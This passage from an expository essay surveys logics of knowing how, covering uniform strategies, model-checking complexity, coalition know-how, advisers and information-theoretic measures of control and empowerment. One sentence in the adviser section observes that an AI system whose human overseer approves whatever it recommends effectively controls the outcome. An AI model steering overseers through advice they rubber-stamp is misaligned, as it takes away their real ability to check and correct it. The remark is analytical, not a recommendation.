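Schobbens's definition also gives the right answer, because it evaluates the whole plan at once. "Board the bus for home; on any bus, get off at the first stop; in a familiar street, walk home" is a uniform strategy that works from the station, so no extra clause is necessary. With perfect information, evaluating whole plans and working backwards always give the same answer. Jamroga and colleagues show that with imperfect information they can give different answers. Working backwards can miss an ability,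 as it does at the bus station. It can also attribute to an agent an ability she lacks, for example if she is at her goal but cannot tell it from a place that has no route to the goal. Starting the calculation from states in which she knows that she has reached the goal prevents this error for a single agent, but the calculation still misses some real abilities.

The corrected clauses and the whole-plan test can also disagree. Suppose only the first stop of the right bus is in the traveller's town. Clause 3 then does not apply, because two of her three acts on the bus would take her to the wrong place, so the station is no longer in the collection. But the plan above still works. Which verdict is better depends on whether a person who has forgotten which bus she is on will still remember to get off at the first stop, for which a note in her pocket would be enough.

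### One plan, chosen in advance

The know-how operator that takes two formulas, one for a starting condition and one for a goal, is the work of the philosopher and logician Yanjing Wang. Areces, Fervari and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Semantics for Multi-Agent Knowing How Logics*, restate his definition before they revise it. Kh(ψ, φ) means "when ψ holds, the agent knows how to make φ true". A *plan* here is a finite sequence of acts. The formula is true if there is one plan with two properties:

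- From every state where ψ holds, the agent can carry the plan through to the end, however its earlier steps turn out.
- Every way of carrying it through ends in a state where φ holds.

For the safe with the covered display, "Kh(the code is 0, the safe is open)" is true because the plan "type 0" works whenever the code is 0. But "Kh(the robber is at the keypad, the safe is open)" is false, because "lift the cover, then type 0" fails if the code is 1 and "lift the cover, then type 1" fails if it is 0. The robber can open the safe by lifting the cover and typing whatever he sees, but that strategy branches, and a sequence of acts cannot branch. He therefore knows how to open the safe by Schobbens's definition but not by Wang's.

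Wang's operator is more generous in another respect, because it does not require the agent to be able to recognise the starting condition. The robber who cannot see the code still "knows how to open the safe when the code is 0". This is true throughout the model, since a formula with Kh in front holds in every state or in none. The operator describes a general competence, like knowing how to mend a puncture, more than a particular person's position at a particular moment.

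Areces and colleagues have a different complaint. In Wang's logic, an agent can fail to know how only because the world offers no suitable sequence of acts. The following two laws hold as a result:

- If φ is true wherever ψ is true, then Kh(ψ, φ). The plan is to do nothing.
- If Kh(ψ, φ) and Kh(φ, χ), then Kh(ψ, χ). The agent puts the two plans end to end.

Both laws treat the agent as omniscient to some degree, because they turn facts about the whole model into things the agent knows. Areces and colleagues remark of the second law that someone may know how to do each half of a task without having worked out how to combine them.

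In their revision, each agent has a set of plans, some of which she cannot tell apart. She knows how to get from ψ to φ if, for some group of plans that look alike to her, every plan in the group works from every ψ state. Their example is a person baking a cake who can mix in nine ways, including beating, folding and whipping. She may recognise these as different movements, but she does not realise that they sometimes give different results. She is able to carry out an adequate plan, yet her cakes come out well only some of the time. She might also think that the order of the ingredients doesn't matter, or that opening the oven door five times is the same as opening it once.

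The robber needs one plan that works in all the states he cannot tell apart, while the baker needs all the plans she cannot tell apart to work. On the revised definition, she learns how to make the cake by becoming able to tell the good plans from the bad ones. The two laws above no longer hold in general. A weaker law still holds, though Areces and colleagues admit that it is an idealisation too. Under this law, if she knows how to make φ true, she also knows how to bring about anything that is true wherever φ is. The plans are still sequences, so looking and then typing does not count as a plan here either.

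### How hard it is to check for a plan

According to most of these definitions, an agent knows how if a suitable plan exists, and the baker is the only one who also has to recognise it. Finding the plan is a further task, and computer scientists have measured its difficulty through a problem they call *model checking*. Given a complete description of a finite system and a formula, the problem is to decide whether the formula is true of the system. For ATL, Malvone collects these results:

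| | Agents see every state | Agents cannot tell some states apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Memoryless strategies** | Polynomial time | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| **Strategies with memory** | Polynomial time | Undecidable |

Polynomial time is the usual standard for efficient computation. With perfect information, working backwards from the goal always gives the correct answer, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of transitions in the system times the length of the formula.

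If agents cannot tell some states apart, working backwards is unreliable, as the bus station showed. The alternative is to search for a uniform strategy, which is hard to find but easy to check. An agent with three acts in each of 20 distinguishable situations has 3²⁰ memoryless strategies, or about 3.5 billion. Calling the problem Δ₂ᵖ-complete means that it is as hard as any that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to search questions of this kind. Nobody knows an efficient method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

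A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman announced in their paper on ATL that model checking with memory and imperfect information is undecidable, based on unpublished work by Yannakakis. Others repeated the claim for years without a published proof. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) supplied one.

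The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine, the standard idealisation of a computer, will ever halt. For any such machine, it constructs a game with three agents in which the first two can work together to keep a condition called "ok" true forever if and only if the machine never halts. Each of the two sees only whether one particular signal is on, and each sees a different signal. Histories that look alike to one partner look different to the other. Each partner must act the same way in histories that look alike to it, and this links all the histories into a chain. The pair can avoid an error only by acting out the machine's computation step by step. An algorithm that could decide whether the pair can succeed would therefore also decide whether the machine halts.

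The proof needs a team of two agents who see different things and remember everything, but their goal is very simple. The construction works both for knowing that a strategy exists and for knowing which one it is. Simple programs with bounded loops can compute the strategies, and Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the undecidability comes mainly from the agents' imperfect information.

A lone agent is better off. Her observations so far leave her with a set of states that she cannot rule out. A system with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so we can replace her game with a larger one whose positions are these sets, and she always knows which position she is in. The larger game may be enormous, but it is finite. For agents with memory, Jamroga and colleagues report that the difficulty ranges from exponential time to undecidable, depending on the set-up.

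The problem is also decidable for some teams. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove this for hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. Belardinelli and colleagues prove it for systems in which anything an outsider tells one member of a team reaches every member, provided the formula is only about the abilities of that team's members. Both restrictions limit the differences in private information that Dima and Ţiplea's proof relies on.

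### The perfect reasoner

A robber comes to another safe. Its door displays a 600-digit number, with a notice that the number is the product of two primes and the code is the smaller one. The number determines its prime factors, so one act, typing the smaller prime, opens the safe in every state he considers possible. By both Schobbens's and Wang's definitions, he knows how to open the safe. But no published method would let him factor a well-chosen number of that length on ordinary computers in his lifetime.

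The objection is that these logics credit people with plans they could never find. Dima and Jamroga (2023) argue in *Computationally Feasible Strategies* that treating any function from histories to acts as a strategy may suit agents with unlimited time and reasoning power, but people need strategies they can easily obtain, remember and use.

One reply is that the idealisation can overstate an agent's know-how but not understate it. If no uniform strategy is guaranteed to open a safe, even with memory, then no robber can guarantee that it opens, however clever he is. A finding that a perfect robber lacks know-how therefore holds for real robbers too. Such negative findings are often the ones that matter. Dima and Jamroga mention a secure file system, whose designers want to be sure that an intruder cannot log in as somebody else, however smart his strategy. But the reply does not support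 claims that somebody has an ability, including the claim that a person controls something.

The baker example suggests another answer. If "type this prime" looks the same to the robber as "type that other number", then by the revised definition he does not know how to open the safe. But the logic does not determine which plans look alike to him. The modeller has to decide that beforehand, which requires a view about what the robber can work out.

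Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano responded by limiting how complicated a strategy may be. Their *natural* strategies are ordered lists of rules, each with a condition and an act, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. For the safe with the covered display, the robber can use the following list:

1. If I know that the code is 0, type 0.
2. If I know that the code is 1, type 1.
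3. Otherwise, lift the cover.

The conditions concern only what the agent knows, so any such list is uniform. If the agent has memory, the conditions can describe patterns in the history. The complexity of a strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions, and the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩^≤k φ means that a has a natural strategy of complexity at most k that enforces φ. If "I know", "the code is 0", "the code is 1" and "otherwise" each count as one symbol every time they occur, the robber's list has complexity 5, so the formula holds for him when k = 5 and fails when k is small enough.

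According to Malvone, the limit also makes checking these formulas decidable, even for agents with memory and imperfect information, because there are only finitely many lists of a given size. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) presents a tool that does this. In practice, checking is still slow. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), existing procedures search through the candidate lists within the limit, and this is the bottleneck.

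Length is a doubtful measure of difficulty, though. With 100,000 codes, the robber's list needs a rule for each code and has a complexity of 200,001, but "look, then type what you see" is no harder for a person to remember than before. Malvone considers it an open problem whether total size is the right measure. For the door with the primes, the measure understates the difficulty, because "in every case, type this number" has a single trivial condition and so the lowest possible complexity. A limit on length therefore excludes plans that are too long to remember but not short plans that are too hard to find.

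Dima and Jamroga object instead that any particular limit is arbitrary. If a user has a ten-symbol recipe for getting an espresso from a machine, they see no reason why an eleven-symbol recipe should be too complex. They borrow an idea from cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can break it. They consider a family of games of growing size and ask for a single Turing machine that wins all of them and whose running time grows no faster than some chosen rate. They prove that agents allowed exponential time have abilities that agents limited to polynomial time lack. They also prove that having one method for the whole family is not the same as having some quick method for each game.

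This is a more principled limit than a number of symbols, but whether agents have an ability of this kind is undecidable even for severely restricted inputs. Dima and Jamroga do identify a few decidable cases. Their machine also receives a full description of the game as input, and a person trying to open a safe seldom has one.

Dima and Jamroga give an example that shows what the limit leaves out. A coffee machine makes espressos for n people, and Alice and then Bob take turns to press a button or leave it alone. The machine counts the presses, finds the Fibonacci number at that position in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and writes it in binary. Each digit determines whether one person gets sugar. Bob's cup depends on the last digit, so his coffee is sweet exactly if the number is odd. Bob can see everything that has happened, and he has a winning strategy. He does nothing until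 the final turn, then computes the Fibonacci number for the current count and presses only if it is even. If he computes it in the obvious way, the time he needs grows exponentially with n.

A far quicker strategy exists, because a Fibonacci number is even exactly when its position is a multiple of three. Bob only has to press at the end if the count so far is a multiple of three. Since this strategy exists, he has the ability even under a tight limit on computing time, whether or not he notices the pattern. He already has all the information he needs, but he will be slow to get his sugar until he works out the pattern or someone tells him.

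## When one party can act and another has the knowledge

A person who cannot find out on her own which act will work may have a partner who already knows. Whether the two together know how to reach their goal depends on what they can tell each other and which of them has to come up with the plan. Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish these cases with their "gambling robots" example, in which two robots play a card game.

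### One deal of the gambling robots

This time the robots are partners, and they win if A ends up with the better card. As before, each robot sees only its own card, A may swap its card for the one left over, and B may make the queen beat the ace.

Suppose A gets the queen and B gets the king, so the ace is left over. If A swaps, it gets the ace, which beats the king under either set of rules. If A keeps the queen, it loses under either set. So the pair wins exactly if A swaps, whatever B does.

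A sees its queen and knows that B has either the king or the ace. If B has the ace, the pair wins only if A keeps the queen and B changes the rules. If B has the king, A has to swap for the pair to win. A doesn't know which card B has, so it cannot work out whether to swap.

B is better placed to choose a plan, because it sees the king and knows that A has either the ace or the queen. If A keeps an ace and swaps a queen, the pair wins in both cases. B does not know which A will do, but A can see its own card and so can carry out the plan. The pair therefore wins if B announces this plan before they play, but has no plan that is sure to win if A has to choose one.

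Jamroga and Ågotnes turn this into a general test. A joint plan must prescribe acts that each robot can choose by looking at its own card, and it must win in every deal in a set that depends on who has to identify the plan. If the robots pool their information, the set contains only the deals that neither can rule out. What a group would know after pooling is its *distributed knowledge*. If each robot must identify the plan separately, the set contains every deal that at least one of them cannot rule out.

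*Common knowledge* is more demanding. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For this test the set contains every deal that one can reach from the actual one by a chain of deals, where each link joins two deals that look alike to one of the robots. The verdicts for the deal with A's queen and B's king are:

| Who must identify the plan | Deals in which it must win (A's card first) | Is there such a plan? |
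|---|---|---|
| **Both, after pooling** | Queen–king | Yes |
| **B alone** | Queen–king, ace–king | Yes |
| **A alone** | Queen–king, queen–ace | No |
| **Each robot separately** | Queen–king, ace–king, queen–ace | No |
| **Both, as common knowledge** | All six | No |

The chain in the last row runs from queen–king to queen–ace, which A cannot tell from queen–king, then to king–ace, which B cannot tell from queen–ace, and on through king–queen, ace–queen and ace–king. Since the chain includes both deals in which A holds a queen, no plan can pass. It also connects all the deals, so the robots never have common knowledge of a winning plan.

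Jamroga and Ågotnes conclude that no single notion of group knowledge fits every case. Robbers who can talk before a job only need to have the information among them. If they must coordinate on the spot without talking, they should ideally have common knowledge of the plan.

But a team does not always need common knowledge. Suppose A has the ace and B has the queen. Both robots know that they win if A keeps its card and B leaves the rules alone. This is not common knowledge, because B thinks A might have the king, and if A had the king, it would think B might have the ace, in which case the plan would lose. Yet B can make sure they win whatever A does by leaving the rules alone, since a queen loses to every other card under the normal rules.

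### Know-how for coalitions

The operators K, S and H, for knowledge, for having an act that guarantees a result and for know-how, also apply to groups. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, define them for a *coalition* C, which can be any set of agents:

- K_C φ: the members of C would know φ if they pooled their information.
- S_C φ: C has a joint act that makes φ true at the next step, whatever the other agents do.
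- H_C φ: one and the same joint act of C makes φ true from every state that C's pooled information leaves open.

In one example from the literature, three agents vote left or right, and the majority decides where the system goes next. Left wins in the first state, and right wins in the second and third. Agents a and b cannot tell the first state from the second, while b and c cannot tell the second from the third. In the second state, any two agents can force a win by both voting right. But the coalition of a and b does not know how to win, because for all they know left is correct. The coalition of b and c does know how, since right wins in both of the states they consider possible.

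The banker and the robber are a more lopsided coalition. Only the banker knows the digit that opens the safe, but while he is at lunch, only the robber can type it. Neither of them individually knows how to open the safe, but the coalition does.

Naumov and Tao give eleven axioms and prove that they are complete, meaning that every formula true in all models of this kind follows from them. Four are standard axioms for distributed knowledge, one says how coalitions combine their powers, and one says that no coalition can bring about a contradiction. The other five concern know-how:

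- H_C φ → S_C φ. A coalition that knows how to reach a goal has a joint act that reaches it.
- ¬H_C φ → K_C ¬H_C φ. If a coalition does not know how, its members would discover this by pooling their information.
- H_C (φ → ψ) → (H_D φ → H_{C∪D} ψ), provided that C and D have no members in common. If one person knows how to ensure that the safe opens if the keypad has power, and another knows how to ensure that it has power, the two together know how to open the safe.
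- H_C (φ → ψ) → (K_C S_nobody φ → H_C ψ). Here S_nobody φ means that φ will come about whatever anyone does. If C knows this, it can count on φ as it would on a partner's contribution.
- K_nobody φ → H_nobody φ. A group with no members cannot rule out any state, so K_nobody φ means that φ is true everywhere. Such a φ will be true at the next step without anyone's help.

From these axioms Naumov and Tao derive that a coalition with know-how also knows that a strategy exists, or H_C φ → K_C S_C φ:

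1. H_C φ → S_C φ is an axiom.
2. A coalition knows everything that is provable, so K_C (H_C φ → S_C φ).
3. By a standard axiom for knowledge, it follows that K_C H_C φ → K_C S_C φ.
4. A coalition that knows how also knows that it knows how: H_C φ → K_C H_C φ.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give H_C φ → K_C S_C φ.

To prove step 4, suppose C knows how. Nobody can know a falsehood, so C does not know that it lacks know-how, and by another standard axiom C knows that it does not know this. By the second axiom in the list above, a coalition without know-how would know that it lacked it. C can therefore conclude that it has know-how. The converse of the derived law is false, as the robber at the keypad shows.

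Monotonicity also follows, meaning that if a coalition knows how to do something, so does every coalition that contains it. This is reasonable for a panel of experts who meet to share everything they know, which is one of the cases Naumov and Tao have in mind. It is less reasonable for the banker and the robber, who as a coalition know how to open the safe even if the banker would rather die than reveal the code. H_C φ therefore describes what a group could do if its members shared their information, whether or not they will.

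### Groups that need several steps

Coalitions in this logic act once, with all members acting simultaneously. *Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025) allows plans of any length in which the group's pooled information determines the next act. A group knows how to reach a goal if it has such a plan and its pooled information guarantees that the plan will end with the goal achieved.

Liu and Wang also distinguish three sources of group action. Two people can carry a heavy couch round a corner, a single act that neither can do half of alone. One mathematician may know how to prove a lemma and another how to derive a theorem from it, so the pair can prove the theorem by taking turns. Two doctors can treat a patient's two illnesses independently at the same time.

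In a harder version of the last case, each doctor is sure of one illness and unsure of the other, and the right treatment for each illness depends on whether the patient has both. So neither doctor alone knows how to cure even the illness she is sure about. Once they share their diagnoses, they know how to cure both.

Some principles still hold for longer plans. If a group knows how to get into a position where it would know how to reach its goal, it already knows how to reach the goal. But the third axiom in the list above, on which Naumov and Tao rely heavily, fails for two reasons. Two subgroups' plans may take different numbers of steps, so that the first result no longer holds when the second is achieved. Their actions may also clash, as when one person opens a door while another closes it.

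The clash cannot arise in Naumov and Tao's logic, because it requires know-how to work no matter what outsiders do. If I can ensure that the door is open at the next step whatever you do, you cannot ensure that it is closed. In Liu and Wang's models, people outside the group do not affect the result of its act, so one person can know how to open the door while another knows how to close it. Their operator therefore better suits teams that nobody is trying to obstruct. They leave to future work the case where a group has a leader who plans for the other members.

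### Knowing how somebody else could do it

The banker at lunch knows how the robber could open the safe. Naumov and Tao call this *second-order know-how*. One party, C, has it about another party, D, if a single act by D would bring about the result from every state that C considers possible. D may not know which act that is.

In *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2019) apply the idea to a murder. In October 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff at her parents' house. Tarasoff was an undergraduate who had lost romantic interest in him. Less than two months earlier, Poddar had told Lawrence Moore, a psychiatrist at the university's clinic, that he intended to buy a gun and murder her. Moore informed the campus police.

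Her parents could have hired a bodyguard or taken her on a long holiday. But such measures are temporary, so the parents would have needed to know roughly when the danger would come. Naumov and Tao reduce this to a game with two possible states, in which Poddar's depression reaches its peak either in October or in November. Poddar attacks or does not, and the parents take their holiday in one month or the other. Tatiana dies if he attacks in the month when the family is at home:

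| | Parents go away in October | Parents go away in November |
|---|---|---|
| **Peak in October** | She survives | She dies if Poddar attacks |
| **Peak in November** | She dies if Poddar attacks | She survives |

The parents cannot tell the rows apart, so they are in the robber's position. The university can tell them apart and knows that the parents should go away in October, but it has no act of its own in the model.

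The parents sued the university, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this may mean warning her or people likely to tell her. Naumov and Tao express the duty to warn with a formula that is true of C, D and an outcome if two conditions hold:

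- The outcome came about.
- Before it did, C knew how D could have prevented it.

The formula is true of the university, the parents and Tatiana's death. When C and D are the same party, it expresses ordinary blame for something that party knew how to prevent. Poddar, for example, could have prevented the death by not attacking.

Several laws follow from this definition. Nobody can owe a warning to a group with no members, since such a group can do nothing. If C satisfies the formula for some outcome, C knew beforehand that it would satisfy it if the outcome came about, so C cannot plead ignorance of its position. A third, more awkward law is that if the university satisfies the formula, so does any larger group that includes it, such as the university together with every florist in Berkeley. Naumov and Tao describe four ways to limit the charge to a smallest group but do not choose between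 them, because they think the choice depends on the situation.

The formula identifies who had something worth telling. A court has to settle separately whether they warned anyone, and whom, because the formula would be just as true if the university had telephoned the parents every day and not been believed, or had no way of reaching them.

Naumov and Tao's definition also covers only advice of the form "do this". In the card game, B has a king and knows that A should keep an ace and swap a queen. No single act of A wins in both of the deals B considers possible, so by this definition B does not know how A could win. Jamroga and Ågotnes count B as able to identify the plan, because they let a plan depend on what A can see. Their example is a consulting firm that works out a production plan for a company's employees to carry out. Real advice often depends on what the person acting can see.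 For example, a doctor on the telephone can say "if the rash fades when you press it, wait until morning" without knowing what the patient's skin looks like.

### Acting blind while a partner watches

The party with the knowledge may be unable to share it. Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, describe an alarm clock with two buttons and no display. The "reset" button turns the alarm off, and the "toggle" button switches it between on and off. The owner may have pressed something in her sleep, so in the morning she does not know whether the alarm is on. Her AI assistant can read the clock's memory, but it cannot press the buttons, send her messages or observe which button she presses.

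The owner knows how to turn the alarm off without seeing it, because pressing reset turns it off whatever state it was in. She also knows how to turn it on, by pressing reset and then toggle. For these goals, the assistant's information can only reduce the number of presses she needs.

What the two of them cannot get is common knowledge. Suppose the alarm was off all along and she presses reset once. She knows that it is off, and so does the assistant. Each also knows that the other knows. The next level fails, for the following reason:

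1. The owner cannot rule out that the alarm was on before she pressed reset.
2. If it was on, the assistant saw it go from on to off, which either button would have caused. The assistant would then have to allow that she pressed toggle.
3. If she had pressed toggle without knowing the earlier state, she would not know whether the alarm was now on or off.

So the owner does not know that the assistant knows that she knows the alarm is off. Pressing reset again helps only a little. Farestam and Gurov prove that after n presses, the statement "everyone knows that everyone knows … that the alarm is off" is true up to 2n levels of "everyone knows" and false at 2n + 1, so no number of presses makes it true at every level.

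They compare this with the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals can communicate only by messengers who may not arrive, so they never reach common knowledge of when to attack. The owner's presses are the messages, and some of their content is lost whenever the alarm goes from on to off. Such a loss keeps the generals from attacking, since neither wants to attack alone, but it doesn't harm the owner as long as she only wants the alarm off, because nothing the assistant does can affect that. It would matter if she had to do something that was safe only if the assistant was sure of what she knew.

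### Following an adviser

Now let the partner speak. The robber is in the vault with the two-code safe, and someone telephones him and names a digit. "Type the digit that the adviser names" is a uniform strategy, so he can certainly carry it out. Whether it opens the safe depends on how the message relates to the code:

| | Adviser names the code | Adviser names the other digit |
|---|---|---|
| **Robber types the named digit** | Safe opens | Door jails the robber |
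| **Robber types the other digit** | Door jails the robber | Safe opens |
| **Robber leaves** | Safe stays shut, robber goes free | Safe stays shut, robber goes free |

This is his original problem again, except that the unknown is now the adviser's reliability instead of the code. He knows how to act only if he can rule out one of the columns.

If the adviser knows the code and is honest, and the robber knows this, the robber can rule out the second column and will know the code as soon as he hears the digit. He knows how to open the safe even before the telephone rings, because the plan "wait for the call, then type what you hear" works whichever digit it is. The adviser is then as useful to him as the display under the cover.

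All three conditions matter. If an honest adviser has misread the code, the robber types the wrong one and goes to jail. If she is honest and well informed but he has no reason to trust her, she gives him a plan that would work, but he does not know that it would. But the adviser need not be truthful. If the robber knows that she always names the wrong digit, he can type the other one. (With 100,000 codes, a known liar is much less helpful, because each lie eliminates only one code.) He needs to know the rule by which she chooses her messages. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) makes the same point with a formal game, in which an observer learns a fact from another agent's act if she knows that agent's strategy and learns nothing about it otherwise.

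Suppose next that the adviser knows the code but has aims of her own, and that the robber will type whatever she names. She can open the safe by naming the code or put him in jail by naming the other digit, so she has know-how for both outcomes without touching the keypad. The robber still has counterfactual influence, but the adviser steers the outcome.

The point holds beyond safes with two codes. If a keypad had a hundred buttons, each with a different effect, an adviser who knew them all could produce any of those effects through someone who asked her which button opened the door and pressed whichever one she named. Second-order know-how together with obedience amounts to know-how, and it covers everything the obedient party can do, including things he would never have chosen. The same is true of a consultant or navigator whose advice is always followed, and of an AI system whose human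 overseer approves whatever it recommends.

She cannot take away the robber's option to leave, but once he has decided to type, he has nothing left to fall back on.

He may try to work out which column he is in from what the adviser wants. If she is to get half the contents, naming the code seems to be her only sensible choice. But this inference assumes that she expects him to follow her advice. Even a loyal accomplice would name the wrong digit if she thought he would do the opposite of what she said.

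Her record is weaker evidence than it looks. If she has given him the right code for fifty safes, she could be an honest adviser, or she could be waiting for a safe worth betraying him over. If he cannot rule out the second possibility, he does not know, in the strict sense, that following her advice will work this time.

More advisers can help if he knows something about them as a group. If three people who know the code each name a digit and at most one of them is dishonest, the majority is always right, so he knows how to open the safe without knowing whom to trust. If there are two advisers and at least one is honest, he can type the digit when they agree and leave when they don't. A dishonest adviser can still keep the safe shut by naming a different digit, but she can no longer send him to jail.

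## How much control partial knowledge gives

Any robber would rather have an adviser who names the right digit nine times out of ten than no adviser, but by the definitions so far she leaves him no better off. The logics leave out probabilities, so we have to attach them to the states to work out how much she helps.

### A hidden bit

The simplest case has one hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent also chooses 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 exactly when her choice differs from the bit.

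| | She chooses 0 | She chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bit is 0** | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 |
| **Bit is 1** | Outcome 1 | Outcome 0 |

In both rows, changing her choice flips the outcome. She therefore always has counterfactual influence, and nobody else can interfere.

Suppose she wants outcome 1 and knows nothing about the bit. She succeeds only if her choice differs from the bit, so either choice works half the time. Tossing a coin to decide does not help, because it only averages the two success rates.

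A gauge now shows her the bit, but its reading is wrong 10% of the time, whichever value the bit has. To get outcome 1, she chooses the opposite of the reading, and to get outcome 0, she copies it. Either way, she succeeds exactly when the gauge is right, which is 90% of the time here and always with a perfect gauge.

These success rates are easy to understand, but they are an awkward measure of control because they don't account for how often a random choice would succeed. Here, choosing at random succeeds half the time, so a 50% success rate amounts to no control. At a safe with 100,000 codes, a robber who succeeded half the time would be doing far better than chance.

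### Counting in bits

Information theory provides a scale on which no control is always zero. If something has two possible values with probabilities p and 1 − p, our uncertainty about it in bits, its *entropy*, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For p = 0.1, the entropy is 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152, or about 0.469 bits.

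The *mutual information* between two things is how much learning one reduces our uncertainty about the other. Suppose the agent aims at outcome 0 half the time and at outcome 1 the other half. The mutual information between her aim and the outcome is then how much we learn about the outcome from being told her aim.

- **She knows nothing about the bit.** The outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever she aims at. Our uncertainty is 1 bit before we hear her aim and 1 bit afterwards, so she transmits 1 − 1 = 0 bits.
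- **Her gauge is wrong 10% of the time.** Our uncertainty is 1 bit at first. Once we know her aim, only the gauge's errors are left, and they contribute 0.469 bits. She transmits 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bits.
- **She knows the bit.** Her aim tells us the outcome, so she transmits 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The *capacity* of a channel is the highest mutual information one can get by varying how often one uses each input. The gauge's errors leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the outcome however she divides her aims. An even split is therefore best, because it gives the two-valued outcome its maximum total uncertainty of 1 bit.

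The scale rises slowly at first as the gauge becomes more accurate. A gauge that is right 60% of the time gives her only 0.03 bits, and one that is right 99% of the time gives her 0.92.

These bits connect the outcome to her aims, not directly to her acts. If she knows the bit and always aims at 1, she chooses 0 and 1 about equally often, and the outcome is always 1. An onlooker who recorded her choices and the outcomes but could not see the bit would find no connection between the two, and might conclude that she had no control. He can detect her control only by comparing occasions on which she had the same information.

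### The most that an observation can add

There is a limit to what an agent can gain by looking before she acts. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, considered a controller that tries to make the state of a system less uncertain. An *open-loop* controller acts without observing the state, and a *closed-loop* controller observes first. They proved that

reduction in uncertainty with observation ≤ greatest reduction without it + information gained about the state.

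The last term is the mutual information between the state and the controller, so one bit of observation allows at most one extra bit of reduction in uncertainty. A later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004), proves this in a few steps. Let D be the largest reduction in uncertainty that any single act can achieve, from any starting probabilities.

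1. Once the controller has a particular reading, it has nothing more to go on. It applies one act to the states that are still possible, so the uncertainty that remains given that reading falls by at most D.
2. Averaging over the readings, someone who knows the reading has an uncertainty about the final state of at least H(state given reading) − D.
3. Someone who does not know the reading is at least as uncertain, so H(final state) ≥ H(state given reading) − D.
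4. Therefore H(state) − H(final state) ≤ H(state) − H(state given reading) + D, and the first two terms on the right are the information gained.

Their own example is equivalent to the hidden bit, since one act leaves a bit as it is and the other flips it. Neither act makes an unknown bit any more certain, so D = 0. The gauge that is wrong 10% of the time gives 0.53 bits of information about the hidden bit. An agent who uses it to aim at 1 starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with 0.469, a reduction of 0.53, which meets the bound exactly. With a perfect gauge, the reduction and the bound are both 1 bit.

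She would not always meet it. Suppose the bit is 0 in 80% of cases. Its uncertainty is then only 0.722 bits, and the gauge yields 0.358 bits, less than before because its reading is partly predictable. If she follows the gauge, she is wrong 10% of the time, so the outcome still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty and the reduction is only 0.253. The other 0.105 bits do not make the outcome more certain. They only help someone who sees the reading judge how far to trust the outcome, since a reading of 0 is right 97% of the time and a reading of 1 only 69%.

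The size of D depends on the actions available to the agent. The alarm clock's toggle button only flips the state, so D = 0, while the reset button removes one bit of uncertainty without any observation. In some systems, every available action spreads the possible states further apart. If each action doubles the spread, the controller has to learn one bit at every step just to keep its uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic system, the logistic map, with a controller that kept it near one point for a hundred steps. The system began fluctuating again as soon as they switched the controller off.

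The bound covers a single act. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the version for several steps is very weak. It adds up the information at each step and guarantees only that at least one strategy stays within the resulting limit. Other strategies may exceed it, because the sum omits correlations between earlier measurements and the current act. We can therefore conclude little from it about an agent who looks around, remembers what she saw and acts later.

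The bound also concerns uncertainty about the outcome, not success. A gauge that is always wrong gives a full bit of information. An agent who trusts it gets the same outcome every time and meets the bound exactly, but never gets the outcome she wants. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged that control requires more than limiting a system's entropy, but they regarded the ability to limit it as a prerequisite.

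### Empowerment

The same idea of a channel underlies a measure of control that does not refer to any goal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for something that animals of any species might usefully seek when they have no particular task. They noticed that a player of the board game Othello tends to do better the more moves she has available, and that money and social status also bring options. Counting acts is not enough, because two acts may have the same result and one act may have several. They therefore defined *empowerment* as the capacity of the channel from an agent's acts to what her sensors register afterwards:

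empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing acts, of I(acts; later sensor state),

where I is the mutual information. If every act has exactly one result, this is the logarithm of the number of results she can tell apart. The banker in the vault can open the safe, get himself locked in or leave, so his empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

For an agent with incomplete information, the answer depends on what she knows when she acts. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, distinguish three quantities, which give three different answers for the hidden bit:

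| | What the calculation assumes | Hidden bit |
|---|---|---|
| **Context-free empowerment** | She knows only how likely each state is | 0 bits |
| **Contextual empowerment** | She has some information, here the gauge that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| **Average state-dependent empowerment** | She knows the state | 1 bit |

The first figure is 0 because one has to average the two rows of the table before looking at the effects of her choice, and after averaging, each choice leads to either outcome half the time. Each quantity in the table is always at least as large as the one above it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) explain in *Keep Your Options Open* that this is because an agent can always ignore what she knows. They call the state-specific version "objective" and the version based on the agent's own sensory history "subjective". Jamroga and colleagues use the same two words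 for the two tests of strategic ability, and confusing them carries the same danger. An engineer who knows the hidden bit and calculates the agent's empowerment state by state will credit her with a full bit, even if the agent cannot use any of it.

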